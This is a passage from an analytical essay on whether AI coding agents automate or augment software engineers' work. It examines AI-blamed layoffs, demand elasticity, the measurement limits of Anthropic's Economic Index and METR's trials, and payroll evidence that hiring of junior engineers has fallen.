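They expect better AI to change which decisions people make, but not to reduce the amount of deciding. Once any company can hand a decision to an agent, making it well no longer gives a company an advantage, so competition moves to harder decisions. Software also keeps getting more complex, so they see no limit to this process. They also argue that teams would risk their own survival by shipping important code without testing and understanding it. If they are right, even instant and perfect coding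 would change the job only a little, because coding was already a modest share of it.

This argument holds only if people keep the work that comes before and after coding, such as review, but many organisations already let agents review agents' code. If law and shared norms keep people in charge, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope, the amount of work left for people will depend on rules as well as on technology and demand.

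Narayanan and Kapoor also bet that non-engineers will not write most new software. The inventors and promoters of FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL all raised hopes that ordinary people would soon program for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor say this never happened because the difficulty was judgement, not syntax. The billing analyst and many people in Anthropic's interviews don't contradict the bet, because they mostly built tools for their own departments, and the bet concerns software that companies sell and depend on.

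Their optimism about jobs depends on two claims. The first is that demand for software is highly elastic. They support it with history and examples, such as modern cars that run on roughly a hundred million lines of code, but do not estimate the elasticity. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the long-run response as an empirical question that productivity gains alone cannot answer. The response probably differs between markets. In one part of the GitHub study, developers released more mobile apps but people did not spend more time using them. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that consumer software competes for a fairly fixed amount of attention, whereas companies still have many processes that software could take over.

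They also claim that firms can't easily replace engineers with agents. If firms could do so easily, more demand for software would not mean more demand for engineers.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

If agents were replacing engineers, layoffs would be an obvious place to look. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three cases that made headlines in 2026 and found other explanations for each:

- Block, which makes Cash App, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder Jack Dorsey said AI made smaller teams possible. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist there reported "very limited gains in productivity".
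- Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April, and its chief executive mainly cited AI. An activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the cuts were in various roles in one division, augmented reality, and not spread across programming jobs.
- Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May as it announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press linked the two, but the chief executive said that none of it had to do with AI and that the company was removing layers of management.

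Narayanan and Kapoor say they did not pick these cases to suit their argument and that every such story they examined turned out the same way. They also cite a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it is received better than citing financial problems. In another survey, of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because of AI already in use. The job losses in anticipation of AI did not depend on what the tools could do, which fits Tadepalli's view that the tool doesn't decide the outcome.

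Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing mass-layoff notices to tick a box if technology or automation contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had, in a notice covering 46 of about 25,000 workers laid off in the state. This is limited evidence that AI caused few layoffs, because a company may like to tell investors about AI but prefer not to tell a labour department. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms may be under-reporting.

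Firms can reduce their engineering staff without dismissing anyone by replacing fewer of the engineers who leave. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto found that employment in programming-heavy occupations was still growing, but that its growth had slowed sharply since ChatGPT's release. Slower growth in the industries employing these workers did not explain the change. Narayanan and Kapoor put the shortfall in growth at about three percentage points a year.

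*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a tool. It covers 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code with GitHub and regularly reviewed their contracts with it. The firms had set their review schedules before GitHub launched its coding assistant, Copilot, for large companies in January 2023. Reviews were a convenient time to buy Copilot, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt it sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. After a year, adoption had cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people to 39 at an average firm. Departures and total technical staff did not change detectably.

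Raymond and Dillon measured the net effect of several forces, including a firm's incentive to produce more software and its need for less labour per unit. In the formula's terms, demand did not grow enough in the first year to make up for the labour saved. This is weak evidence about the long run, because firms may take years to find new uses for cheap software, as banks took years to open more branches. The data also end in June 2025, before most firms had agents. People whom large firms didn't hire may also have found work at smaller ones.

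### When jobs survive but expertise loses value

Even if employment holds up, engineers' pay could fall, which the formula doesn't capture because it counts hours and keeps the wage fixed. If two tools each double an engineer's output in a market with a demand elasticity of 1.5, both raise the hours of work by 41%. But the first might take over only standard code and routine tests, while the second takes over design as well. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning about expert tasks, the first should raise senior engineers' pay and the second should lower it.

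Tadepalli could reply, correctly, that pay also depends on demand, and that a big enough rise in demand would lift wages even for easy work. But the two tools would still have different effects at every level of demand. Jobs and pay can also move in different directions, as they did for American taxi drivers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are mainly concerned with the value of expertise. On that question, Tadepalli's argument shows that the tool is not enough to predict the result, but it doesn't show that the tool is irrelevant.

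Programmers seem to have lost on both counts. Their median pay rose 19% between 2018 and 2025, from $84,280 to $100,390, while consumer prices rose by more than a quarter. The most skilled programmers may have become developers, which would lower the median without anyone taking a pay cut.

### Will demand keep growing?

A high elasticity in the past is no guarantee of one in the future, and Bessen's own industries are a warning. His rough estimates of the elasticity of demand are:

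| Industry | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen explains the fall in textile jobs by how people's purchases change as cloth gets cheaper. When cloth is expensive, people buy a first set of clothes and little else. As the price falls, they buy more clothes and then curtains, and purchases grow quickly. Eventually they have all the cloth they want, and a lower price hardly changes what they buy. Productivity kept rising, so jobs that had multiplied for decades began to disappear. The American broad-cloth industry had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports also contributed to the decline, especially after the mid-1990s.

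Nobody knows how far along that path software is. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand is nowhere near its ceiling. But faster progress also uses up demand faster. If agents multiplied output per hour by 100 and the elasticity of demand were 1.5, customers would have to buy a thousand times as much software. Their purchases have grown by more than that since 1950, but the growth took seventy-five years. Bessen limited his optimism to the ten or twenty years after 2019, because markets might saturate after that and AI might by then replace whole occupations.

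Replacement is the greater danger if agents come to do most of the sequence from design to release. Under the formula, engineers gain most from elastic demand when agents do nearly everything, because each remaining hour of human work then supports a very large amount of software. The gain falls to zero once agents also do the last step. The firm with the billing page might want fifty more features once each costs almost nothing, but this would create work for the senior engineer only as long as each feature needed the engineer's judgement.

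*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with either people or AI workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, which would create jobs under the simple formula, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, more from reduced hiring than from layoffs. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by less than one point, because firms expanded enough to add AI workers without cutting human workers. AI did about a third of the work in all three cases. A simulation can't measure what real firms will do, but this one shows that an elasticity just above 1 may no longer protect workers once AI can fill a whole position.

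The official projections cannot resolve this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* describes a method that assumes technology will progress much as it has before, and calls the uncertainty about AI "very high". In its latest projections, published in August 2026, the Bureau expects employment of software developers to grow 10% from 2025 to 2035, down from the 16% it projected for 2024 to 2034.

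## Whether usage data can show which tasks are automated

Demand projections don't show how much of engineers' work agents have already taken over. AI companies seem well placed to find out, because they hold records of what people ask their models to do. Anthropic (2025) launched its Economic Index that February with an analysis of millions of anonymised conversations with its AI model, Claude. Later editions have classified new samples as automation or augmentation. Journalists tend to report the split as news about jobs, as in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), and several economists have used the data in their own research.

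### How the index labels a conversation

For its March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from both its chat website, Claude.ai, and its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude. A Claude model reads the transcripts, and Anthropic's researchers see only aggregated results. The model places each conversation in a three-level hierarchy of tasks from the O*NET database, as *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes. It also judges how the person and Claude divided the work, and picks one of five interaction modes:

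| Interaction mode | What the person does | With the export button | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the task and takes the result | Asks for a button that exports invoices | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over the task, then reports back on the result | Pastes in error messages until the button works | Automation |
| Task iteration | Develops the work together with Claude | Proposes columns, sees a draft, suggests a better layout | Augmentation |
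| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Asks how the billing code stores refunds | Augmentation |
| Validation | Does the work and asks for a check | Asks whether hand-written code could leak another customer's invoices | Augmentation |

Feedback loops, which count as automation, can be hard to distinguish from task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a person who asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. If the senior engineer rejects the first version of the export button and asks for simpler code, that is probably a feedback loop too. If the engineer adds a sentence explaining how to simplify it, the model may classify the conversation as task iteration instead.

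Some conversations get no label because the model could not classify them or because Anthropic withheld the result to protect privacy. Demirer and colleagues found that this left 1,066 of the 3,364 O*NET tasks in one release of the data with no labeled conversations.

### The figures since 2025

Anthropic's results differ more between products than between years:

| When | Product | Reported result |
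|---|---|---|
| First edition, February 2025 | Chat | 57% augmentation |
| 2025 study of coding | Claude Code | 79% automation, against about half in chat |
| September 2025 edition | Chat | About 50% automation |
| September 2025 edition | API | 77% automation |
| November 2025 data | Chat | 52% augmentation |
| February 2026 data | Chat | Augmentation slightly up |
| February 2026 data | API | Automation sharply down |

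The chat figure has stayed between about 50% and 57%, a small range given how much the models improved over the year. The API figure in Anthropic's September 2025 edition was high partly because companies' programs send a request and take the answer, usually with nobody there to discuss a second draft. A person may still review the answer later, such as when a clerk approves a letter that Claude drafted overnight, but the API records contain only the request and the reply.

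The share of API use labeled as automated then fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026. A change in the API sample is a more likely explanation than businesses handing work back to people. Coding had been moving from the chat website to the API, where Claude Code accounted for a growing share of the traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and the index labels each call as a separate task. A call from the middle of a job can include test results, corrections and a half-finished draft, so a model that sees only that call could easily mistake it for collaboration. In the same report, Anthropic describes coding as moving from augmentative use in chat to "more automated workflows" in the API, which is hard to reconcile with the falling automation share unless the label works differently on fragments of an agent's session.

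In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic compared its products by how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks. About two-thirds of the average gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same kind of work. To produce a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single instruction. Some of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same class of model.

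The same task can therefore look augmented in one product and automated in another. A firm that moved its engineers from the chat website to Claude Code might appear to have automated much of their work in a week, although each engineer was still responsible for the same features.

The June edition also linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. People with a larger share of automated sessions were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. Anthropic could not rule out that people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more to it, although the pattern held among people who had used Claude for similar lengths of time. The result makes it hard to treat an automated session as a sign that the person who started it is losing work. But it is little evidence of how automation affects anyone else who might have done the task,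 and respondents worried more about their colleagues' jobs than about their own.

### Counting the same data differently

Jadhav and Danve (2026) used the index in *The AI Skills Shift* and report that 78.7% of observed interactions are augmentation, compared with 57% in the index's first edition. They infer that AI is overwhelmingly enhancing human work. They also say Anthropic's earlier research found a ratio of roughly four to one in favour of augmentation, but the 57% figure implies a ratio of about four to three.

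Jadhav and Danve counted feedback loops as augmentation, which is defensible because a person who keeps sending corrections is doing part of the work. In their data, directive use made up 21.3% of interactions, feedback loops 32.5%, learning 29.9%, and task iteration and validation together 16.3%, so augmentation accounted for 78.7%. Under Anthropic's rule, which counts feedback loops as automation, the same interactions are 53.8% automation and 46.2% augmentation.

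Jadhav and Danve also started from data on individual tasks, and counting tasks can give a different result from counting conversations. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have 980 conversations about debugging, of which 40% are augmentation, and ten conversations about each of two rarer tasks, of which 80% are augmentation. Of the 1,000 conversations, 408 are augmentation, or 41%. But augmentation is the majority in two of the three tasks, or 67%. Counting tasks gives software much less weight, because tasks from computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of chat conversations in February 2026 but are a far smaller share of the tasks in O*NET.

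Demirer and colleagues help separate the two effects. They took the same number of tasks, 3,364, kept Anthropic's rule, and labelled each task by whichever group had more of its conversations. Both papers appear to use the task-level file in the March 2025 release of Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025). After dropping tasks without usable labels and matching the rest to occupations, Demirer and colleagues had 1,626 entries for augmentation (69%) and 721 for automation (31%).

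| Who counted | Unit | Feedback loops count as | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first edition | Conversations | Automation | 57% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Tasks, by majority | Automation | 69% |
| Jadhav and Danve | Task data, weighting unstated | Augmentation | 78.7% |
| Jadhav and Danve's shares under Anthropic's rule | Task data, weighting unstated | Automation | 46.2% |

On this evidence, counting tasks explains about 12 of the 22 percentage points between 57% and 78.7%, which leaves about 10 for feedback loops. But in Jadhav and Danve's own figures, feedback loops account for 32.5 points. Both calculations can be right about the same tasks only if the weighting differs a lot. The 32.5-point share looks too high, because in seven example tasks from Demirer and colleagues, feedback loops average about 7% of conversations and range from none to 24%. Seven examples are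 too few to settle the matter, but the 78.7% figure is a poor basis for the training policies that Jadhav and Danve recommend.

One of the printed examples, preparing and managing large databases, is close to what a billing engineer does. Anthropic's rule classifies 48.2% of the task's usage as augmentation and 47.9% as automation, so a majority count records the task simply as augmentation. Counting feedback loops as augmentation instead of automation changes the split to 73% augmentation and 23% automation.

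### When a person reviews the agent's code

The index and the chaining paper also differ in how they classify the most common way of working with an agent, in which an engineer asks for code and then reviews it. The chaining paper labels a step by whether a person checks its output. The index labels a task by how the person and Claude interacted, regardless of where the task falls in a longer sequence of work.

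| What the engineer does | Economic Index | Chaining paper |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the button once, then reads all the code before accepting it | Automation | Augmented |
| Asks for code and tests together, and checks only the tests | Automation | Code automated, tests augmented |
| Sends error messages back until the button works | Automation | Augmented |
| Asks how the program stores refunds, then writes the code by hand | Augmentation | Manual |

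Demirer and colleagues call this a difference of definition, but it has practical consequences for anyone citing the index. A careful reviewer and a careless one who give the same instruction get the same label, even though the careful one is still using expertise that the firm pays for.

### What happens outside the session

Most review happens after the session ends, often in another program. The engineer may read every line of the export button's code, rewrite half of it or delete it. Less than half of the agents' code survived in the open-source sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The index would have labelled those sessions the same way if all the code had survived.

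People with many agents cannot read everything the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six times as many hours as employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output. Many have turned to what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor the agents. As agents produce more, people probably check a smaller share of the work, but a count of directive sessions would not show this.

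Logs also miss work done with other companies' tools. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate time savings from a month of Claude Code transcripts by seven of its technical staff, but the transcripts left out other coding agents and chat tools. In addition, when one Claude session starts another, the messages Claude writes may be mistaken for a person's. A check of 100 messages from METR's most advanced user found no such mistakes, but the risk should grow as more agents give instructions to other agents.

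A transcript usually doesn't show who did the task before. The index assigns a conversation to the occupation that normally does the task, whoever is asking. Managers were 23% of the respondents in Anthropic's June survey, yet management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, which suggests that managers mostly use Claude for other kinds of work. If a billing analyst asks for an export button, the index records a software task. She may have taken the task from a junior engineer, or she may have been copying invoices by hand, and the record would look the same. Anthropic's interviews with companies found changes that logs could not show, such as reorganised roles and vacancies that firms chose not to fill.

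### Would anyone have done the work?

Sometimes an agent does a task that nobody was doing before. A firm may have gone years without an export button because building one was not worth a week of an engineer's time, and added it only because an agent could do so in an hour. The agent did a task that a person could have done, but no worker lost that task.

METR (2026) shows how this distorts estimates of productivity. Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day and, without AI, writes four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change and does nothing for documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes eight code changes a day. METR calculates the gain in two ways:

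- For the *old* tasks (four documents and four changes), the work takes 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%.
- For the *new* tasks (four documents and eight changes), the work would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes 8, a gain of 50%.

If people choose their tasks well, the gain in the value of their work is between the speedup on their old tasks and the speedup on their new ones. In METR's example the gain is 41%, assuming that value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes. If AI instead cuts a code change from five hours to one, the three figures are further apart, at 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks.

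Usage logs show only the tasks people do once they have AI, which can differ from the tasks they did before. METR raises this problem with an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic that Claude could raise output across the economy by about 17%. They took the 11% of work, weighted by wages, for which people regularly used Claude, and assumed that Claude made it five times as fast (0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.17). But people give Claude the jobs it speeds up most. Translating one paragraph five times as fast with Claude doesn't make someone five times as fast at every kind of translation. METR uses the term "Cadillac Task" for a task that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds little value relative to the time AI seems to save.

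Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked three AI models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Across 41 core contributors in the second quarter of 2026, 8% of individual working days produced changes estimated to need more than 24 hours of unaided work. The share was 2% in the second quarter of 2025 and below 1% in the third. The models ranked the changes in almost the same order, but for a typical change the highest estimate was two and a half times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers "would build less, or build differently."

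A task labeled "automation" in a usage log may be one that a colleague, the user or nobody would otherwise have done. The AI displaces another worker only in the first case.

### Patents, goals and labels written by AI

Autor et al. (2024) tried to avoid some of these problems by analyzing the texts of patents instead of conversations. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled the job titles within an occupation, which indicate what the workers produce, and as automation if it resembled the tasks the workers carry out. Many occupations scored highly on both.

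The distinction was still useful despite the overlap. Once the researchers separated the two kinds of invention statistically, augmenting inventions raised demand for labour across occupations and automating ones lowered it. This supports the distinction better than the index can, because it connects the labels to what happened to workers afterwards. But the method needs decades of data, and a patent shows that someone invented a technology, not that firms adopted it. A coding agent also has no fixed list of uses to compare with a job description.

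Researchers at Microsoft label conversations with the Copilot chatbot twice, once for the work activity the user wants to accomplish (the user goal) and once for the activity the AI performs (the AI action). If an engineer asks why a test fails and Copilot explains, the user goal is to fix a program and the AI action is to teach. If Copilot rewrites the code, the goal and the action are the same. The researchers can therefore distinguish helping with a task from doing it, without deciding whether a back-and-forth counts as collaboration. The labels still can't show whether the engineer later checked the code.

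The companies' results are also hard to compare because they group conversations at different levels of detail. Anthropic sorts conversations by O*NET task, according to *Where can AI be used?*. Microsoft sorted about 200,000 conversations into broader categories called intermediate work activities. OpenAI used the same categories for about a million ChatGPT conversations but reported the results at a still broader level.

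In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model's assessments instead of conversation data. They had the model assess whether current technology could feasibly take over part of each of 18,797 tasks in each of 124 countries, and whether it would substitute for workers, augment them or do both. The model classified about 45 to 55% of the exposed tasks, meaning those the technology could partly take over, as both, with neither effect clearly dominant. Where it chose one effect, substitution was more common than augmentation in every country.

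These scores are an AI's judgements about what is feasible, and they could contain errors that repeating the questions would not reveal. Garg and his co-authors therefore compared them with real behaviour. The scores predicted firms' use of production technology better than fixed scores did in 11 of 12 countries, but their standardised association with actual Claude use for individual tasks was very weak, at about 0.02. The large middle category is still informative because a model that could answer "both" did so for about half of the exposed work, whereas the index has to classify every labelled conversation as either automated or augmented.

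### Shares of code and research

AI companies also publish figures for how much of their own work AI does. InfoQ reported that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4% in February 2026, so a company that makes coding agents is a poor guide to how everyone else works.

The share of code written by AI measures who produced the text, but not how precisely an engineer specified the result or how closely anyone checked it. As agents write more of the code, that share will approach 100% and become less informative, even though the way people and agents divide design and review may still be changing quickly.

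In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes to track how much of the whole AI research and development process AI performs. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how employees did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

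By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. The sample started from tasks that employees had to do, so it avoids the index's bias towards work that people chose to bring to Claude. A scale with several levels also records changes that a two-way label would hide. However, one Claude model rated another's work, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation as a capable researcher. The increase may also partly reflect many tasks crossing a single threshold at about the same time. Whether work that Claude "led" counts as automated still depends on how it is supervised. The chaining paper would call it augmented if a researcher checks Claude's results before using them.

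### METR's trials with developers

An experiment can compare the same people working with and without AI, a comparison that usage logs don't include. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, as Fortune reported. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had thought AI was speeding them up, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points, according to METR (2026).

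That result applies to the tools of February to June 2025 and is now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

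METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

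The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so METR thinks the estimates understate the gains. The size of the gains is still unknown, and the developers' reluctance is weak evidence of it because the first group had misjudged their own speed. In a later survey on how AI had changed the value of people's work, METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they remembered that result.

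Even with full participation, METR would have measured how long tasks took, not whether the developer, a colleague or nobody would otherwise have done them. METR is considering shorter, more intensive and better-paid trials, or a return to giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but make recruiting even harder.

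## What has happened to junior and senior software engineers

Labels for AI use would be more useful to policymakers if they predicted what happens to jobs. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for such a link in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Their paper's title, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, compares young workers to the birds that miners took underground because gas would harm the birds first.

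### Payroll records since ChatGPT

The 2025 paper ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work AI could speed up, and compared employment across age groups after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm so that changes affecting the whole firm would not distort the result. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to their less exposed peers, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where Anthropic's Economic Index labelled the use of AI as automation, which seemed to support the distinction between automation and augmentation.

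An August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same firms, up to June 2026. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. The picture is different for the youngest workers:

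| Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | Ages 22–25 | Ages 35–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% | About +10% |
| Three least exposed fifths | +10% | Between +5% and +16% |

Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations stood at 89% of its earlier level, 19% below the 110% it would have reached had it kept pace with that of their peers. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The 16% in the 2025 paper came from a comparison within firms, so it is not directly comparable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the simpler figure, partly because their within-firm estimates became more sensitive to the details of the method after they improved how they match job titles to occupations.

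The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers in exposed jobs left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did for their less exposed peers. Base pay did not diverge much, though the figures leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's income.

A firm can reduce the number of engineers it employs aged 22 to 25 without laying anyone off, because engineers leave the age group when they turn 26. Suppose a company has 100 engineers in this group, and each year it hires 25 people aged 22 while 25 others turn 26. If it cuts hiring to 20 a year, it will have 95 engineers in the group after one year, 90 after two and 80 after four.

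### Whether the labels predict employment

Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave each occupation a score for automation and one for what the index calls augmentation. (They now write "complementary" because "augmenting" has a separate technical meaning in economic growth theory.) They then estimated how each score related to employment, holding the other score and overall AI use constant.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation above average for automation. The effect shrank with each older age group. A higher score for complementary use was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40, about 2.4 points for those aged 41 to 49. The results were similar with the index's March 2025 release, which covered only the chat product, and with later releases that included API traffic, even though the same kind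 of work is labeled very differently in the two products.

The labels do predict something, but the evidence has weaknesses. Occupations with high automation scores also account for more Claude conversations, averaging 0.73% each in the highest automation group and 0.05% in the lowest, so a ranking by automation is partly a ranking by use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results after dropping occupations with little use. But in the later releases, ranking occupations by complementary use alone gave a mixed pattern.

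The timing also makes it unclear which change caused the other. The employment changes begin in 2022, and the index was first released in 2025. A firm that stopped hiring juniors in 2023 to save money might have had its senior engineers hand the juniors' work to Claude two years later. In that case, the lack of juniors would have led to the automation.

The result also fits only part of Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise. They predicted that automating the expert part of a junior engineer's job would lower juniors' pay and let more people into the field. In the payroll data, the number of young workers fell and base pay hardly changed. One possible reason is that the newcomers are people like the billing analyst, who builds software but isn't recorded as a software developer. Another is that employers find it easier to stop hiring than to offer graduates less. A third is that a firm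 with a coding agent may have no use for juniors even at lower pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer an explanation based on the knowledge the work requires. They distinguish codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, from tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. A new graduate knows a programming language's syntax and the standard ways to structure a program, both of which appear in the text AI models learn from. The senior engineer at the firm with the billing page remembers why the system stores refunds in an unusual way, which perhaps nobody ever wrote down.

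### Young and older developers

Sivan, citing Stanford research, reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. Employment of all young workers in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations fell by 11% over a longer period. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that older workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations stayed fairly stable or continued to grow.

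A single employment figure for the occupation would hide this difference between younger and older engineers. Suppose a company has 10 engineers under 26 and 90 older ones (the numbers are invented). It lets the younger group shrink by 20% and, because its experienced engineers are now more productive, increases the older group by 5%. It then has 8 younger engineers and 94.5 older ones, or 102.5 in total. An economist who saw only the total would record 2.5% growth and might well conclude that AI had augmented software engineers, even though the company had a fifth fewer junior jobs for graduates.

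Like the total, the label hides differences between younger and older developers. In the payroll study, every developer gets the same automation score, but that score predicts a loss in employment for 23-year-olds and almost none for 50-year-olds, so the prediction depends on age as well as the label. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, but that result could hide a similar shift between younger and older workers.

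### Anthropic's own engineers

Anthropic can observe this closely because it makes a coding agent and employs engineers who use it constantly. Wilmers and colleagues studied the company's workforce in October 2026. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed account from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, they interviewed 17 employees and combined employment records, AI usage logs, staff surveys, calendars and managers' hiring scorecards.

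| Share of juniors at Anthropic | Early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Among technical staff | 21% | 14% |
| Among new technical hires | 27% | 9% |

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year. The technical share of its staff fell from 61% to 56% because hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew faster. A company of 1,000 people with the starting shares would have 610 technical staff, including 128 juniors. After tripling, with the later shares, it would have 1,680 technical staff, including 235 juniors. The number of juniors would have almost doubled, while the number of more senior technical staff would have tripled. The periods do not match exactly, so the calculation is rough, but Anthropic probably employs more junior engineers than it did. However, juniors' share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%,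 so the number of juniors joining each year fell unless total technical hiring at least tripled.

In an April 2026 survey, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. More than half of managers said they were looking for different skills, giving more weight to judgement and the ability to work independently, and less to technical specialism. One employee said that Claude's effect on performance engineers, who make programs run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for".

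Output per person rose, and individual employees produced more as they took up new tools. Engineers were saving code five times as often as six months earlier, and sales staff closed more deals. Wilmers and colleagues warn that more code does not necessarily mean better code or a better business, and that early adopters are not a random group.

The six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours at Anthropic in August 2026 counts the running time of sessions that employees directed, excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes a 40-hour week for each person. An engineer who runs six agents at once all day therefore reaches the ratio without getting six people's work done. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

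Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites their estimate that a member of the engineering and research staff would need 424 hours, or more than ten 40-hour weeks, to read everything their agents write in a week.

Anthropic's hiring suggests that it is short of people who can decide what an agent should do and quickly tell whether the result is any good. If it were only short of attention, it might be expected to hire more juniors too. Hochstein, a software engineer, reads the study in a similar way. Juniors have usually carried out well-defined tasks, which agents can now do, whereas companies do not yet trust agents to make a senior engineer's judgements. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders,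 told an interviewer that the company hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

Other employers may not follow the same path. Anthropic's engineers know Claude unusually well, and the company had strong commercial reasons to use it wherever it could. It can also be choosier than a regional insurer when hiring experienced engineers. It was growing so fast that it could find new work for people whose tasks disappeared. For example, once AI could write the short texts for its website, the design team that used to write them moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. A company with a flat headcount has fewer places to move people, so the same tools might lead to dismissals there, or it might adopt them much more slowly.

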